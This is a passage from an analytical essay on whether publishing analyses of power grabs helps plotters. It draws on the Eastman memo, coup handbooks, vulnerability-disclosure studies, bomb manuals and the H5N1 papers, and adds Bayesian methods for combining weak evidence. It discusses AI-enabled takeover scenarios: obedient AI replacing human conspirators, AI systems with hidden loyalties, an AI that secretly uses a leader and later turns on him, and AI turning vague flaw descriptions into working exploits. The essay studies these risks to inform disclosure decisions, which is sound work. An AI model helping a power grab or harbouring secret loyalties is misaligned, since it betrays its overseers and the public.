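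Edward Foley, another law professor, published a more detailed article, "Preparing for a Disputed Presidential Election", before the 2020 election. Foley worked through how a disputed count might unfold and where the law was unclear, which the subtitle described as an exercise in assessing and managing risk.

Foley's article was used to look for a way to keep Donald Trump in office. In the autumn of 2020, the law professor John Eastman and Bruce Colbert, who ran a public policy organisation, exchanged comments on a draft letter proposing to Trump that his campaign ask the Supreme Court for five orders. The comments cited the article in support of four of them, often by page number. One of the four would have declared that the vice president alone decides which votes to count.

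Eastman disagreed with it. He wrote that nothing in the Twelfth Amendment, which sets out how the votes are opened and counted, suggested that the vice president could decide this on his own. The reply was that he had given only half of the arguments in Foley's article. Foley had presented both sides, as a careful scholar should, and a reader could pick the side he wanted.

By 23 December Eastman had changed his mind. He was finishing a memo with edits from another lawyer, Kenneth Chesebro. According to The New Republic, the memo called the Act "likely unconstitutional" without fully explaining why, and urged that it be disregarded. Foley's article hadn't changed since the autumn, but Trump had since lost the election. The article alone therefore can't have persuaded Eastman, though it may have made the argument easier to assemble once he wanted it.

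The memo also left out part of Foley's analysis that counted against the plan. On Election Law Blog, Foley pointed out that if a standoff left the count unfinished, the Twentieth Amendment would govern what happened at noon on 20 January. The House could then argue that its Speaker, the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, should become acting president. Colbert's draft had discussed this danger at length. A plotter who read Foley's article carefully could have concluded that the plan was likely to backfire, so the article could discourage an attempt as well as assist one.

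### Was the plan lawful?

Eastman maintained that the plan was legal. If he had been right, it would have been an aggressive use of the vice president's powers rather than a seizure of power, so the legal question affects whether the case belongs in this section.

Conservative lawyers were among those who rejected his reasoning. National Review's *The Eastman Memo Is a Tragedy of Errors* (2021) found no precedent for a vice president using the Twelfth Amendment to decide alone which votes to count. It added that, on Eastman's reading, Thomas Jefferson's supporters had handed control of the 1804 election to Aaron Burr, the vice president they distrusted most. The Volokh Conspiracy (2021), a legal blog, relayed two points from the law professor Derek Muller: Eastman had argued the opposite after the 2000 election, when Al Gore was vice president, and the new Congress had adopted the Act's counting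 rules for itself on 3 January 2021, so they would have applied even if the Act was unconstitutional.

In a memo to Vice President Mike Pence the day before the count, his counsel, Greg Jacob (2021), reported that Eastman had acknowledged Pence would immediately be sued for violating numerous statutory provisions. Jacob also noted that no state legislature had appointed or certified an alternative set of electors. Eastman could reply that an unconstitutional statute is not binding, but he had been reluctant to test that view in public. In an email of 23 December, Eastman (2020) opposed congressional hearings on the Act, partly because they "could invite counter views". He thought it better for Pence to act boldly and let others challenge him, expecting the Supreme Court to decline to hear the case.

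Much of this is known only because of the investigation that followed. Eastman tried to keep his emails confidential as a lawyer's communications with his client. The January 6 Select Committee's *Defendants' Memorandum of Law* (2022) opposed him in court, arguing that he had been more than an adviser. The memorandum is one side's argument, not a court's finding. The emails are stronger evidence because Eastman wrote them before he knew how the plan would end.

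Legal scholarship could help a plotter by giving officials who would refuse an openly illegal order a respectable argument for complying, which Luttwak's handbook could not do. Pence was offered such arguments and still refused to go along. His own counsel had examined them, and the Claremont Review of Books recounts that Michael Luttig, a retired conservative judge, advised Pence that his only responsibility was to count the votes faithfully.

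The article probably made little difference to the attempt. The ambiguity was in the text of the Constitution, Ackerman and Fontana had written about it years earlier, and Eastman was a constitutional scholar who could have found it himself. The legal argument was also only one part of the effort to keep Trump in office. Just Security's (2023) memo on a possible prosecution also covers pressure on state officials, false slates of electors and the crowd that attacked the Capitol.

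The 2022 overhaul of the Electoral Count Act closed the gap the scholars had described by limiting the vice president to a ministerial role in counting electoral votes. The articles alone had not persuaded Congress to act, but they may have helped once it was ready, because lawyers who had spent years studying the Act could say which provisions to change. Without those lawyers, the reform might have taken longer or left some gaps open. If so, the articles helped defenders more than they helped the plotters, who failed. But Congress fixed the Act only after an attempt that might have succeeded under a different vice president.

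### Copies that nobody found

Citations and emails show that the people planning to keep Trump in office used Foley's article. Evidence about books is usually weaker. People remember the bloodstained copy on Oufkir's desk because it makes a good story, but they don't hear about the officers who owned the same book and never plotted anything.

If we assume that there have been 300 coup attempts since 1968, and that one leader in ten owned Luttwak's handbook because it was a well-known book on the subject, then thirty leaders would have owned a copy even if it had never helped anyone. A few well-attested copies are therefore no evidence that the book makes coups more likely. As with other evidence about plots, investigators are also more likely to find the copies that belonged to people who failed.

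A case-control study would work better. Epidemiologists use this design for rare diseases, comparing people who have the disease with similar people who don't. Researchers could compare 50 coup plotters with 50 officers of the same rank and country who never plotted. If 20 of the plotters and 10 of the other officers owned the handbook, the odds of owning it would be 20 to 30 among the plotters and 10 to 40 among the others. The odds ratio would be (20/30) / (10/40), or about 2.7, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.1 to 6.5. The study would need only 100 officers because it starts with people who have already plotted, while a trial would need hundreds of thousands of leaders.

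Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because an officer who has already decided to stage a coup may then buy a book about it. Researchers would have to show that the plotters owned the handbook before they started plotting, and there would rarely be a record of when they bought it. Researchers would also struggle to identify an officer who read the handbook, decided that a coup was too dangerous and stayed loyal. He would be in the comparison group as someone who owned the book and staged no coup, which would make the book look harmless when it had in fact prevented one.

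Published accounts of what happened when researchers released other dangerous material, such as instructions for making bombs, have some of the same weaknesses.

### If a plan needed fewer people

The plots in this record usually failed because of people no text could control. A major in Manila reported the officers who tried to recruit him, and Pence refused to carry out the memo's plan. Luttwak thinks spying on officers works because a coup requires so many conversations beforehand, any of which an informer might join.

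If AI systems replaced some of those people, as Forethought fears, a good plan might come closer to being enough. Which text the plotters had read would also matter more. Much of a handbook about winning over officers would become obsolete, and an analysis of which officers AI could replace would be more useful than anything Luttwak's readers had in 1968.

Some obstacles would remain. The plan for 6 January needed the cooperation of the vice president, and no AI system can hold that office. An AI system could also refuse to help with a coup and report the request, as the major in Manila did, if its developers had trained it to do so. Forethought's proposed rules are meant to make AI systems refuse.

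The historical cases therefore likely understate how much a text could help a plotter with capable and obedient AI systems. In the example at the start of this section, a plotter had certainly used a text, and there was a 3% chance that the text had decided the outcome. That figure was based on a 10% chance that a change in the plan would decide the outcome. If AI raised that chance to 50%, the 3% would become 15%.

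## What has been measured when dangerous knowledge was published in other fields?

The best measurements of what attackers do with a publication come from computer security, where researchers can compare attacks before and after someone announces a flaw in a program. Such a flaw may let an outsider take control of the computers that run the program. Whoever finds it can announce it to everyone, tell only the company that makes the program, or keep quiet. Shevlane and Dafoe started from this choice in their comparison with AI research.

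### Attacks on decoy computers

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang used data from 14 honeypots, decoy computers that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact. The honeypots recorded all their traffic during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. The team picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and searched the recordings for attempts to exploit each one.

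Some of these flaws were still secret when the traffic was recorded. Arora and colleagues could still count attacks on them because they searched the recordings later, after the flaws had become public and security specialists had worked out what an attack on each one looked like. The secret flaws served as a control group. If attacks on newly published flaws rose while attacks on secret ones didn't, publication was the likely cause.

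By this comparison, publishing a flaw that had no patch (a software fix) added 0.74 attacks a day on each computer, with a standard error of 0.33. Releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by 0.48 a day on each computer. The first result is statistically significant but fragile. It averages eight comparisons between successive periods and comes entirely from the first three, none of which is distinguishable from zero by itself.

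Publication increased attacks in all three of Arora and colleagues' analyses, but the size of the increase depended heavily on the method. When they allowed for lasting differences between flaws, publication added only 0.11 attacks a day, and patching a known flaw seemed to increase attacks. When they also allowed for the time since publication and patching, patching a known flaw reduced attacks by about 31 a day. The data included 2,952 observations, but only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks.

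Patches helped attackers as well as defenders. The first attack came an average of 40 days after a flaw was published without a patch, but 16 days after if a patch was published with it. Arora and colleagues infer that a patch gives attackers new information about the flaw.

The study counted attempts but didn't measure damage, and honeypots can't detect an attack aimed at a particular organisation. That limits what we can learn from it about power grabs, because a plot against a government is highly targeted.

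### Attacks on ordinary computers

Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, looked instead for attacks on real computers. They worked at the antivirus company Symantec and had records of the programs downloaded on 11 million computers whose owners had agreed to share them. They took files that Symantec had since identified as malicious and checked whether anyone had downloaded them before the flaws they exploited became public.

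Researchers found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 not previously known to have been used that early. These attacks lasted 312 days on average before the flaw became public, and 15 of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 computers in that time. After disclosure, the number of attacks increased by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

The upper figure probably overstates the effect of disclosure. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure but antivirus detections afterwards, so the counts aren't directly comparable. Their method also missed early attacks in which the malicious file changed from one victim to the next, which made the earlier counts too low. Growing attacks may also have led to some of the disclosures, because a flaw is more likely to be noticed when attackers use it more widely. Without a control group of flaws that stayed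 secret, the study can't separate these explanations.

Even so, errors in counting alone can't easily explain an increase of several orders of magnitude. A few attackers could exploit each flaw before it was disclosed, and many others gained the ability afterward. This took them little effort, because a program that exploits a flaw can be copied.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared security flaws that were fully disclosed to the public with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner, spread faster and reach more of the target population. According to a summary from Temple University, however, the total volume of attacks stayed the same, with more attacks early in a flaw's life and fewer later.

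A study that stopped after a few weeks would therefore have found a large increase in attacks and missed the later fall. The same could happen with power grabs. Suppose one attempt would be expected in each of the next two decades without a publication, and the publication brings half of the second decade's expected attempts forward into the first. The expected number is then 1.5 in the first decade and 0.5 in the second. After ten years, publication would seem to have raised the number of attempts by 50%, although the expected total over twenty years is unchanged. Earlier attempts can still do more harm, because defenders have had less time to prepare.

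### Now that AI can write the attack

AI systems can now turn a description of a flaw into a working attack, which should give defenders less time. Recent measurements mostly indicate that this time has shortened, but estimates of its length differ.

| Organisation | What it measured | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
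| Rapid7 | Median time from publication to the US government's list of exploited flaws | 8.5 days | 5 days (2025) |
| Zero Day Clock | Average time from disclosure to exploitation | One week (2025) | One day (2026) |
| Mandiant | Mean time to exploit | Not given | About 7 days before the patch (2025) |

The VulnCheck figures come from *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) and Mandiant's from *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine reported Rapid7's in *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) and the Zero Day Clock's in *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (2026). The figures differ so much because the organisations track different flaws and measure between different start and end points. VulnCheck includes old flaws that were first exploited this year, which raises its median. Mandiant's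 average is negative because many attacks began before there was a patch.

VulnCheck's median could also fall without anyone attacking a given flaw faster. The number of newly published flaws grew by 45% in six months, so recent flaws may make up a larger share of those that attackers use. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, much the same as in 2024 and 2025. Garrity concludes that AI's effect has been real but modest so far.

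Google's figures suggest a larger change. It recorded 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in the whole of 2025, which is a yearly rate about two-thirds higher, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Google thinks attackers may be using AI to study patches and announcements, but it doesn't claim to have shown this. In one campaign in August, an attacker began building and testing attacks four days after a security notice for print-management software, and broke into a victim's system less than four hours later. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window* reports that investigators found at least 440 compromised installations in 48 countries, though the attacker gained full administrative control at only 12 organisations.

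Withholding detail may also protect less than it used to. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer who knew roughly what a software flaw concerned and whose AI agents then found it before a patch was public. If a vague description lets an AI system work out the rest, cutting details from a publication gives defenders only a little more time. But this is a single report about software, and guesses about institutions are harder to test than guesses about software.

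Some attackers don't need the publication. In the first half of 2026, 23% of the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's data had been attacked on or before the day they were published. The share was 29% in 2025 and 23.6% in 2024, so there is no clear trend (Garrity, *State of Exploitation 2026*). Publishing a flaw that attackers already know about tells them nothing new and lets everyone else defend themselves. But defenders can be slow even in software. Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*).

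### Why software attacks can be counted

Researchers can measure how disclosing software flaws affects attacks because there are thousands of flaws, most disclosures have a public date, and sensors record attacks even when victims don't notice or report them. They can compare attacks before and after each disclosure, using flaws that are still secret as a baseline for what would have happened without it.

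A change in the rate of attacks can also be detected much sooner when attacks are frequent. For coups, the formula showed that detecting a doubling from three attempts a year would take about eight years of data on each side of a publication. If a computer receives one attack a day on a particular flaw, the same formula gives 7.84 × 3 / 1, or about 24 days on each side. Attacks come in bursts, so the true figure would be longer, but a researcher could still finish within a year.

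Arora's team learned about attacks on secret flaws by keeping recordings and searching them later. Historians could borrow this part of the method. When a scholar publishes a weakness in an emergency law, they could search court records and official archives to see whether anyone had already exploited it. If several officials had, their successors probably learned less from the publication. There would be too few cases to calculate a reliable rate, but the evidence would at least come from people who held power.

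### Bomb-making manuals

Running a working attack program takes little skill, but someone who reads a bomb-making manual still has to build the bomb. In *Beyond the Internet* (2010), the political scientist Michael Kenney argued that this difference is often decisive, disputing the common belief that terrorists can replace training camps with material they find online. He distinguished *techne*, the abstract technical knowledge that a text can contain, from *mētis*, the practical knowledge gained from experience. He argued that manuals mostly supply *techne*, while attacks depend heavily on *mētis*.

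Nicky Reilly's attempt to bomb a restaurant in Exeter in 2008 fits this argument. He had learned from the internet how to make his devices, and one went off in the restaurant's toilets and injured only him.

Other attackers succeeded without known training. David Copeland, who killed three people with a nail bomb in London in 1999, had downloaded bomb-making handbooks at an internet café. Anders Breivik, who killed eight people with a car bomb in Oslo in 2011, had taught himself largely from online sources. He spent months preparing on a rented farm, so his case shows that a patient person with enough privacy can acquire some skill alone, not that skill is unnecessary.

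It is unclear how much published instructions contributed to the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, though many people cite the attack as proof that such instructions work. Prosecutors charged that Dzhokhar Tsarnaev had downloaded an al-Qaeda magazine containing bomb-making instructions. But in a 2014 court filing, they also wrote that he and his brother would have had difficulty building the bombs without training or help from others. If the brothers had help, the magazine may have added little. The download shows that Tsarnaev had the text, and the bombs' resemblance to the instructions suggests that he used it, but neither shows that the attack would have failed without it.

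Training doesn't guarantee success either. Muktar Said Ibrahim, who led the attempted bombings in London on 21 July 2005, had been to a training camp in Pakistan, but his group's bombs failed to explode properly. People can use a handful of famous cases to support almost any view of how much manuals matter.

Court records are useful because police seize computers, which may show when someone opened a file. British law also makes it an offence to possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse, so some defendants are convicted of owning a manual without any evidence that they planned an attack. These defendants could be part of a comparison group for plotters, which is missing from the cases involving Luttwak's handbook. They would still be a poor sample of ordinary readers, since the police had a reason to search all of them.

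Chatbots may leave a better record than manuals do. After a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on New Year's Day 2025, police released questions about explosives he had asked ChatGPT. A log like this shows what someone asked, in what order and when, which is more than can be learned from finding a book in their possession. A chatbot can also answer follow-up questions when something goes wrong, so it might supply some of the practical guidance that Kenney thought texts couldn't. Hong's trial examined this for laboratory work and found no clear benefit in the main test, though its results were uncertain.

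Kenney's argument suggests that publications on power grabs would probably be of little help to most readers, who have never commanded soldiers or run a ministry. They might be more help to generals and heads of state, who already have the practical knowledge and may lack only the abstract kind.

### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two research teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass between ferrets through the air. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, and the teams wanted to know whether it could cause a human pandemic. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted its paper to Science, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team, based mainly at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, submitted its paper to Nature.

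The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both manuscripts. In December 2011 the board, which can advise but not censor, recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Its members thought the possible harm was unusually large and outweighed the benefits of full publication. They relied on the manuscripts and their own expertise, and had no data on how likely anyone was to misuse such a paper.

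At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, the participants, mostly influenza specialists, preferred to delay the papers and then publish them in full. The US board met again in late March, read revised manuscripts, heard from both researchers and received a classified briefing. This time it voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May, and Science published Fouchier's in June.

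In new evidence to the board, Fouchier explained that ferrets infected through the air had not died, as many people had wrongly understood from earlier accounts. The board also heard that knowing the genetic changes could help countries watch for dangerous strains, and it concluded that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse. Meanwhile, officials had failed to find a workable way to give the missing details only to the scientists who needed them, so the December compromise was no longer practical.

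None of this measured uplift. The board had better information about the virus in March than in December, and perhaps better information about possible attackers, but it still had to judge how much the text would help an attacker. Michael Osterholm, who was in the minority on Fouchier's paper, complained in a letter that the organisers had designed the meeting to produce the outcome it reached. Whether or not he was right, the board's two recommendations show how much an expert panel's advice can depend on who presents the evidence and which alternatives are available.

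Nobody has publicly linked an attack or an outbreak to either paper, which is only slightly reassuring. By the same calculation as for AI-enabled power grabs, zero attacks in fourteen years is compatible with an average of one every five years. Someone might also have secretly learned from the papers and not yet used the knowledge.

The benefits are also hard to measure, though they are easier to see. Public health laboratories check samples of bird flu for genetic changes associated with infection in mammals, and the two papers gave them more changes to look for. To estimate the benefit, researchers would have to know which warnings came earlier because of the papers and whether anyone acted on them. In 2016 Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, completed a long assessment of this type of research for the US government. The firm put numbers on the risk of laboratory accidents but assessed the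 risk from published information mainly in words. Nobody appears to have measured the net effect.

The dispute also publicized the fact that such a virus was possible. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011, and newspapers covered the argument for months before either paper came out. Even if the journals had permanently removed the methods, other researchers and potential attackers would have known that the experiments worked. An author who wants to withhold part of a governance analysis has to decide before presenting it at a conference or announcing that a fuller version exists.

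### What carries over to governance analysis

| | Software flaws | Bomb-making manuals | H5N1 papers | Governance analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of events | Hundreds of newly exploited flaws a year | Few well-documented attacks | Two papers, no known misuse | No known AI-enabled power grabs |
| Dated exposure | Usually a public disclosure date | Sometimes, from seized devices | Known publication dates, but earlier talks and news reports | Known publication date, but rarely a record of when a leader read it |
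| Observable attempts | Sensors record many of them | Attacks and the plots that police find | Probably hidden until an outbreak | Coups are visible, but gradual takeovers and prevented attempts often are not |
| Speed of repair | Days to months | Often years, through controls on materials | Months or years, through surveillance and vaccines | Weeks for some company rules, years or decades for laws |
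| Dependence on practical skill | Low once someone shares a working attack | High | High | High for most readers, but leaders may already have the skill |

The sizes of the software effects don't transfer to power grabs. Software attacks can multiply thousands of times because anyone can copy the program and run it against another computer, but a reader can't copy control of an army. The small share of software flaws that attackers exploit isn't reassuring either. Google found attacks on only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, but attackers had tens of thousands to choose from and could ignore the inconvenient ones. A head of state who wants to stay in power has only one constitution to work with, and may be interested in every weakness it has.

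The finding that patches help attackers probably applies to laws too. When one country closes a gap in its emergency law, the debate and the new wording show leaders elsewhere what to look for in their own laws. Software companies reduce this problem by sending a patch to everyone at once, but no authority can amend every country's constitution at once. Countries with similar laws could at least prepare their reforms together before publicising the weakness.

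Limited disclosure is harder to apply to power grabs than to software flaws. A researcher can tell a software company about a flaw privately because the company wants to fix it and usually doesn't intend to exploit it. The people able to fix a weakness that enables a power grab may be the ones who would exploit it. The H5N1 board couldn't arrange private access to the details even for scientists it broadly trusted. Anyone planning to share a governance analysis with a restricted group instead of publishing it should first settle who will be in the group and who can remove them.

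## How can weak evidence be combined into a usable estimate?

In the twenty-actor example, a publication raised both the chance of an attempt and its chance of success by a tenth, and defenders had to cut the chance of success by about 17% to offset the added risk. To judge a real publication, an author needs rough values for the same three quantities: how much the text encourages attempts, how much it helps them succeed, and how much defenders reduce their chance of success in response.

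Most kinds of evidence cover only one of attempts, success and the defenders' response. Surveys of ordinary readers mainly help estimate attempts, and red-team exercises mainly help estimate success. The record of what governments and companies did after earlier warnings mainly helps estimate the defenders' response, which is probably the easiest of the three to study because laws and company rules have dates. Experts can estimate all three.

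### Updating on weak evidence

Suppose an assessor thinks a publication is as likely to raise the net risk as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. A panel of experts then concludes that it raises the risk. The assessor has to ask how often such a panel would reach that conclusion if it were true, and how often if it were false. If the answers are 65% and 50%, the likelihood ratio is 65/50 = 1.3. The rule for updating is

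new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The new odds are 1.3 to 1, which is a probability of 1.3/2.3, or about 57%. If the panel had called the publication harmless, the ratio would have been 35/50 = 0.7 and the probability would have fallen to 41%.

Weak evidence from independent sources is stronger when combined, because the likelihood ratios multiply. Starting from even odds, four sources that each favour the view by 1.3 to 1 give odds of 1.3⁴, or about 2.86 to 1, which is a probability of 74%. Getting past 90% would take nine such sources.

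Some facts that sound important have a ratio close to 1. Nobody appears to have documented an AI-enabled power grab since Forethought published its report in April 2025, but this is very weak evidence that the report did no harm. At the rates in the twenty-actor example, the chance of no successful power grab in eighteen months is 97.0% without a publication and 96.4% with one, before defenders respond. The ratio is 0.994, so an assessor who started with a 50% probability that the report did harm should end at 49.8%.

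### When four sources are really one

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the sources' errors are independent. If all four sources rest on the same few experts and the same anecdotes, they count as about one source, and the probability is 57% instead of 74%.

Most cases are somewhere in between. As a rough rule, *n* sources whose errors have a correlation of *ρ* provide as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, four sources are equivalent to 4/2.5 = 1.6 independent ones, and the probability is about 60%.

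Publications on AI-enabled power grabs overlap a great deal in their sources and contributors. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a fictional scenario from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, draws heavily on the Forethought report and thanks all three of the report's authors for feedback and conversations. Hadshar, one of those authors, wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, which recommends both the report and the scenario. Forethought also runs the form that the profile's readers can use to offer to work on the problem. A reader who finds the same claim in all three publications might think that three organisations had confirmed it independently, when two of them may have taken it from the third.

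Sources in a field of a few dozen people can hardly avoid sharing origins, and this is not improper. An assessor should trace each claim to its origin and give one ratio to each group of sources that share an origin. A comprehension test on volunteers, a count of laws that changed after earlier warnings and a panel of coup scholars together provide stronger evidence than three panels of people who work on AI risk, because their errors would tend to have different causes.

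Double counting can change the decision. Suppose a publication would raise the total risk by 2% if it is harmful and lower it by 5% if it is beneficial. With a 57% chance of harm, the expected effect is 0.57 × 2 − 0.43 × 5, a fall of about 1%, so the author should publish even though harm is more likely than benefit. An author who mistook one source for four would put the chance of harm at 74%, expect a rise of about 0.2%, and withhold a text that was worth publishing.

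### Bounding the uplift by what is already public

The sizes in that calculation, 2% and 5%, are harder to justify than the probabilities. An author who can't defend a single figure may still be able to defend a range.

The upper limit on gross uplift comes from what readers could already find. Biosecurity analysts have reasoned this way about AI systems. According to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, a US national commission on biotechnology judged in 2024 that language models did not meaningfully increase the risk of bioweapons beyond existing sources of information. CeSIA added that future models might give more practical guidance. Such limits go out of date, as Anthropic's later results with Claude Opus 4 suggest.

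For a governance analysis, the limit could be set using the exercise in which teams try to reach a draft's argument from public material alone. Suppose a plotter who knows the argument has a 24% chance of success and one who doesn't has a 20% chance. If nine out of twelve teams find the argument unaided, about three-quarters of determined plotters would too, and their average chance of success without publication is 23%. Publication raises it to 24%, a relative increase of about 4%. But twelve teams is a small sample, and the true share that would find the argument could be as low as 43%. Publication would then raise the chance of success by about 10%, and a careful author would use that figure as the upper limit.

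Like the exercise, this limit applies only to people who are already plotting. The effect on attempts needs its own range, which will usually be wider.

### Finding the assumption that flips the sign

Once each quantity has a range, the author can vary the quantities one at a time and see whether the publication's estimated effect changes from beneficial to harmful. The values below are assumptions, except for the range for success, which roughly follows from the exercise just described.

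| Quantity | Central value | Range | Effect on total risk across the range | Sign flips at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in attempts | 10% | 0% to 30% | −16% to +9% | about 19% |
| Rise in chance of success | 5% | 0% to 10% | −12% to −3% | about 14%, outside the range |
| Defenders' cut in chance of success | 20% | 5% to 30% | +10% to −19% | about 13% |

At the central values, the total risk is 1.1 × 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.924 times what it would be without the publication, a fall of about 8%. Varying the success factor alone across its range doesn't change that conclusion, so this author has little reason to pay for a large red-team exercise to measure it more exactly. Either of the other two factors could reverse the conclusion, so the author would do better to find out how defenders have responded to similar reports, and to ask experts and test readers whether the text makes an attempt more tempting.

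Delay also matters here. A safeguard that cuts attackers' chance of success by 20% but arrives after four years gives an average cut of only 12% over a decade. That is below the 13% at which the net effect changes sign, provided that the attackers' advantage lasts the whole decade.

Varying one quantity at a time can miss the effect of several changing together. If attempts rose by 15% and the chance of success by 10%, the total risk would be about 1% higher than without the publication, although neither rise alone would increase it. The author should therefore also calculate the extremes. The risk rises by 36% with every quantity at its worst and falls by 30% with every quantity at its best, which is too wide a range to settle whether to publish.

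The table also doesn't allow for safeguards that might make one group less likely to succeed and another more likely. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar gave the example of audits that look for secret loyalties in AI systems. These audits make it harder for a company to stage a coup, but they could also weaken the company as a check on the government. A well-meaning company might have hidden a way to switch off its systems if officials tried to use them to seize power, and an audit would remove it. She raised a similar doubt about AI tools that help people coordinate, since plotters have to coordinate too. Safeguards like these need a separate figure for each group in the bottom row.

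### Comparing two versions of one text

An author who is only deciding how much detail to include can compare two versions of the text instead of comparing publishing with not publishing. This is easier because factors that affect both versions equally cancel out.

Suppose a general version would raise attackers' chance of success by 2% and lead defenders to cut it by 10%, while a detailed version would raise it by 5% and lead defenders to cut it by 15%. Both versions encourage attempts to the same unknown extent, so that effect cancels out when they are compared. The detailed version leaves (1.05 × 0.85) / (1.02 × 0.90), or about 0.97, times the risk that the general version leaves. To compare them, the author doesn't need to know the base rate, the number of actors or the chance of a scramble.

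The comparison can't show that either version is better than publishing nothing. If writing about the subject at all raised the number of attempts by 30%, both versions would increase the risk, and the detailed one would only be the less harmful of the two. The effect on attempts cancels out of the comparison only if it is the same for both versions, and it wouldn't be if the detail itself made an attempt look more feasible. A survey of readers could partly test this.

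### Who bears the burden of proof?

Even carefully estimated ranges will often include both harm and benefit. The decision whether to publish then depends on what an author should do by default, and people disagree about that.

One answer is to publish unless someone shows that publication does harm. Defenders can't fix problems they don't know about, and secrecy protects people who already have power. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a power grab is much less likely if AI companies publish their best analyses of the dangers, including threats from insiders, and many people take part in those analyses. This is a good reason to worry about too much silence, though he was talking about openness by companies, not defending the publication of every route to a coup. AI researchers have acted on the same principle. Shevlane and Dafoe describe how a University of Washington team built Grover, a system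 that generates fake news, because the team believed defenders benefit from seeing how a malicious actor might use AI.

A rule that lets authors publish anything not shown to be harmful would let them publish everything, because nobody can meet its standard of proof. Detecting a 10% rise in coup attempts would take centuries, and no trial can enrol the leaders who matter.

The opposite rule is to withhold unless someone shows that publication is safe. The best argument for it is that publication can't be undone, while an author who withholds a passage can still publish it later. *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, a report from the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profits, describes how a journal published a method for synthesising horsepox in 2018 despite serious concern among microbiologists that it could help someone bring back smallpox. If the critics were right,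 no later correction could undo the mistake. The US biosecurity board's first recommendation on the bird flu papers came close to applying this rule to their methods.

But safety is as hard to prove as harm. An author who followed the rule strictly would leave weaknesses unfixed indefinitely, and the people best placed to find them privately are insiders. Sharing the text with a trusted few doesn't fully solve this. *How not to write the Cookbook of Doom*, a LessWrong forum post by someone planning research on AI takeovers, suggests showing such work only to vetted readers, but asks, without answering, who has both the ethical maturity and the power to do the right thing with it. Forethought's list of likely perpetrators makes that question harder to answer for power grabs.

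A third approach is to scale caution to the worst plausible outcome, publishing freely when a mistake would be minor and demanding more evidence when it could be catastrophic. Hadshar comes closest to this. She told 80,000 Hours that anyone who thinks they have found a novel way to do something very harmful, in any field, should be somewhat wary of publishing it. The possible harm here is large. 80,000 Hours argues in its profile that extreme concentration of power would probably be hard to reverse, partly because people whose labour has no value can't usefully strike. Hadshar is sceptical that such a regime would last forever, but thinks even ten years of it would be bad enough to justify a good deal of concern.

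This approach is more sensible than a fixed rule, but its supporters can easily overlook that the worst outcome is the same whether a text is published or withheld. Someone could seize power because of the text, or through a weakness that the text would have closed. The size of the catastrophe therefore doesn't favour either choice. It matters more for deciding how much effort to spend on the question. Members of the AI Futures Project team put the chance that the head of an AI company uses AI to become dictator, assuming that AI systems don't take over themselves, at 2% to 20%. A publication that raised that risk by a twentieth would add 0.1 percentage points at the low end and a full point at the high end. Either increase would justify several weeks of checking before publication.

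Scaling caution seems the best of the three options if it is applied passage by passage and both catastrophes are counted. It would let authors publish most of a typical analysis, since a general warning gives readers little that they couldn't find elsewhere. Before publishing details of a new and specific weakness, an author should be able to name a defender who would act on them and say roughly how soon. If there is no such defender, publishing the details could do harm and would have hardly any benefit.

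### What authors say they do

Authors in this field describe their precautions in general terms. The 80,000 Hours profile recommends choosing less adversarial language and favouring safeguards over detailed threat-modelling. It also tells people who lack good judgement about these risks, and have nobody with good judgement to give them feedback, to work on something else. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that authors should think strategically about what they write and get a lot of feedback on tone, which she summarised as "Boring is good." She acknowledged that this makes the work a poor fit for researchers who need to think and write more freely.

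These habits are reasonable, but they make evidence harder to combine. If authors tone down or leave out what they believe, outsiders see a selected sample of their views and may give too much weight to agreement among the published ones. Feedback has a similar effect when the same few people review everything. It will probably catch careless mistakes, but it also makes the reviewers' shared blind spots more common in published work.

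The AI Futures Project published a story about a fictional company, with dates for the events. It is less abstract than Hadshar recommends, although she was among those who gave feedback on it. In the endnotes, the team proposes safeguards, such as early transparency and monitoring that no employee can tamper with, and warns policymakers not to design their rules around this one story. The team also points out that a leader can't easily distinguish an AI system that is loyal to him from one that is using him and will later turn on him, and hopes that this might deter people from attempting a power grab. If it does, the text could lower the chance of an attempt as well as raise it, so an estimate of its uplift should allow for both.

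None of these authors appears to have published an estimate of how much their own work would help someone seize power, or said what evidence would make them withdraw or revise it.

### Records that would make later estimates better

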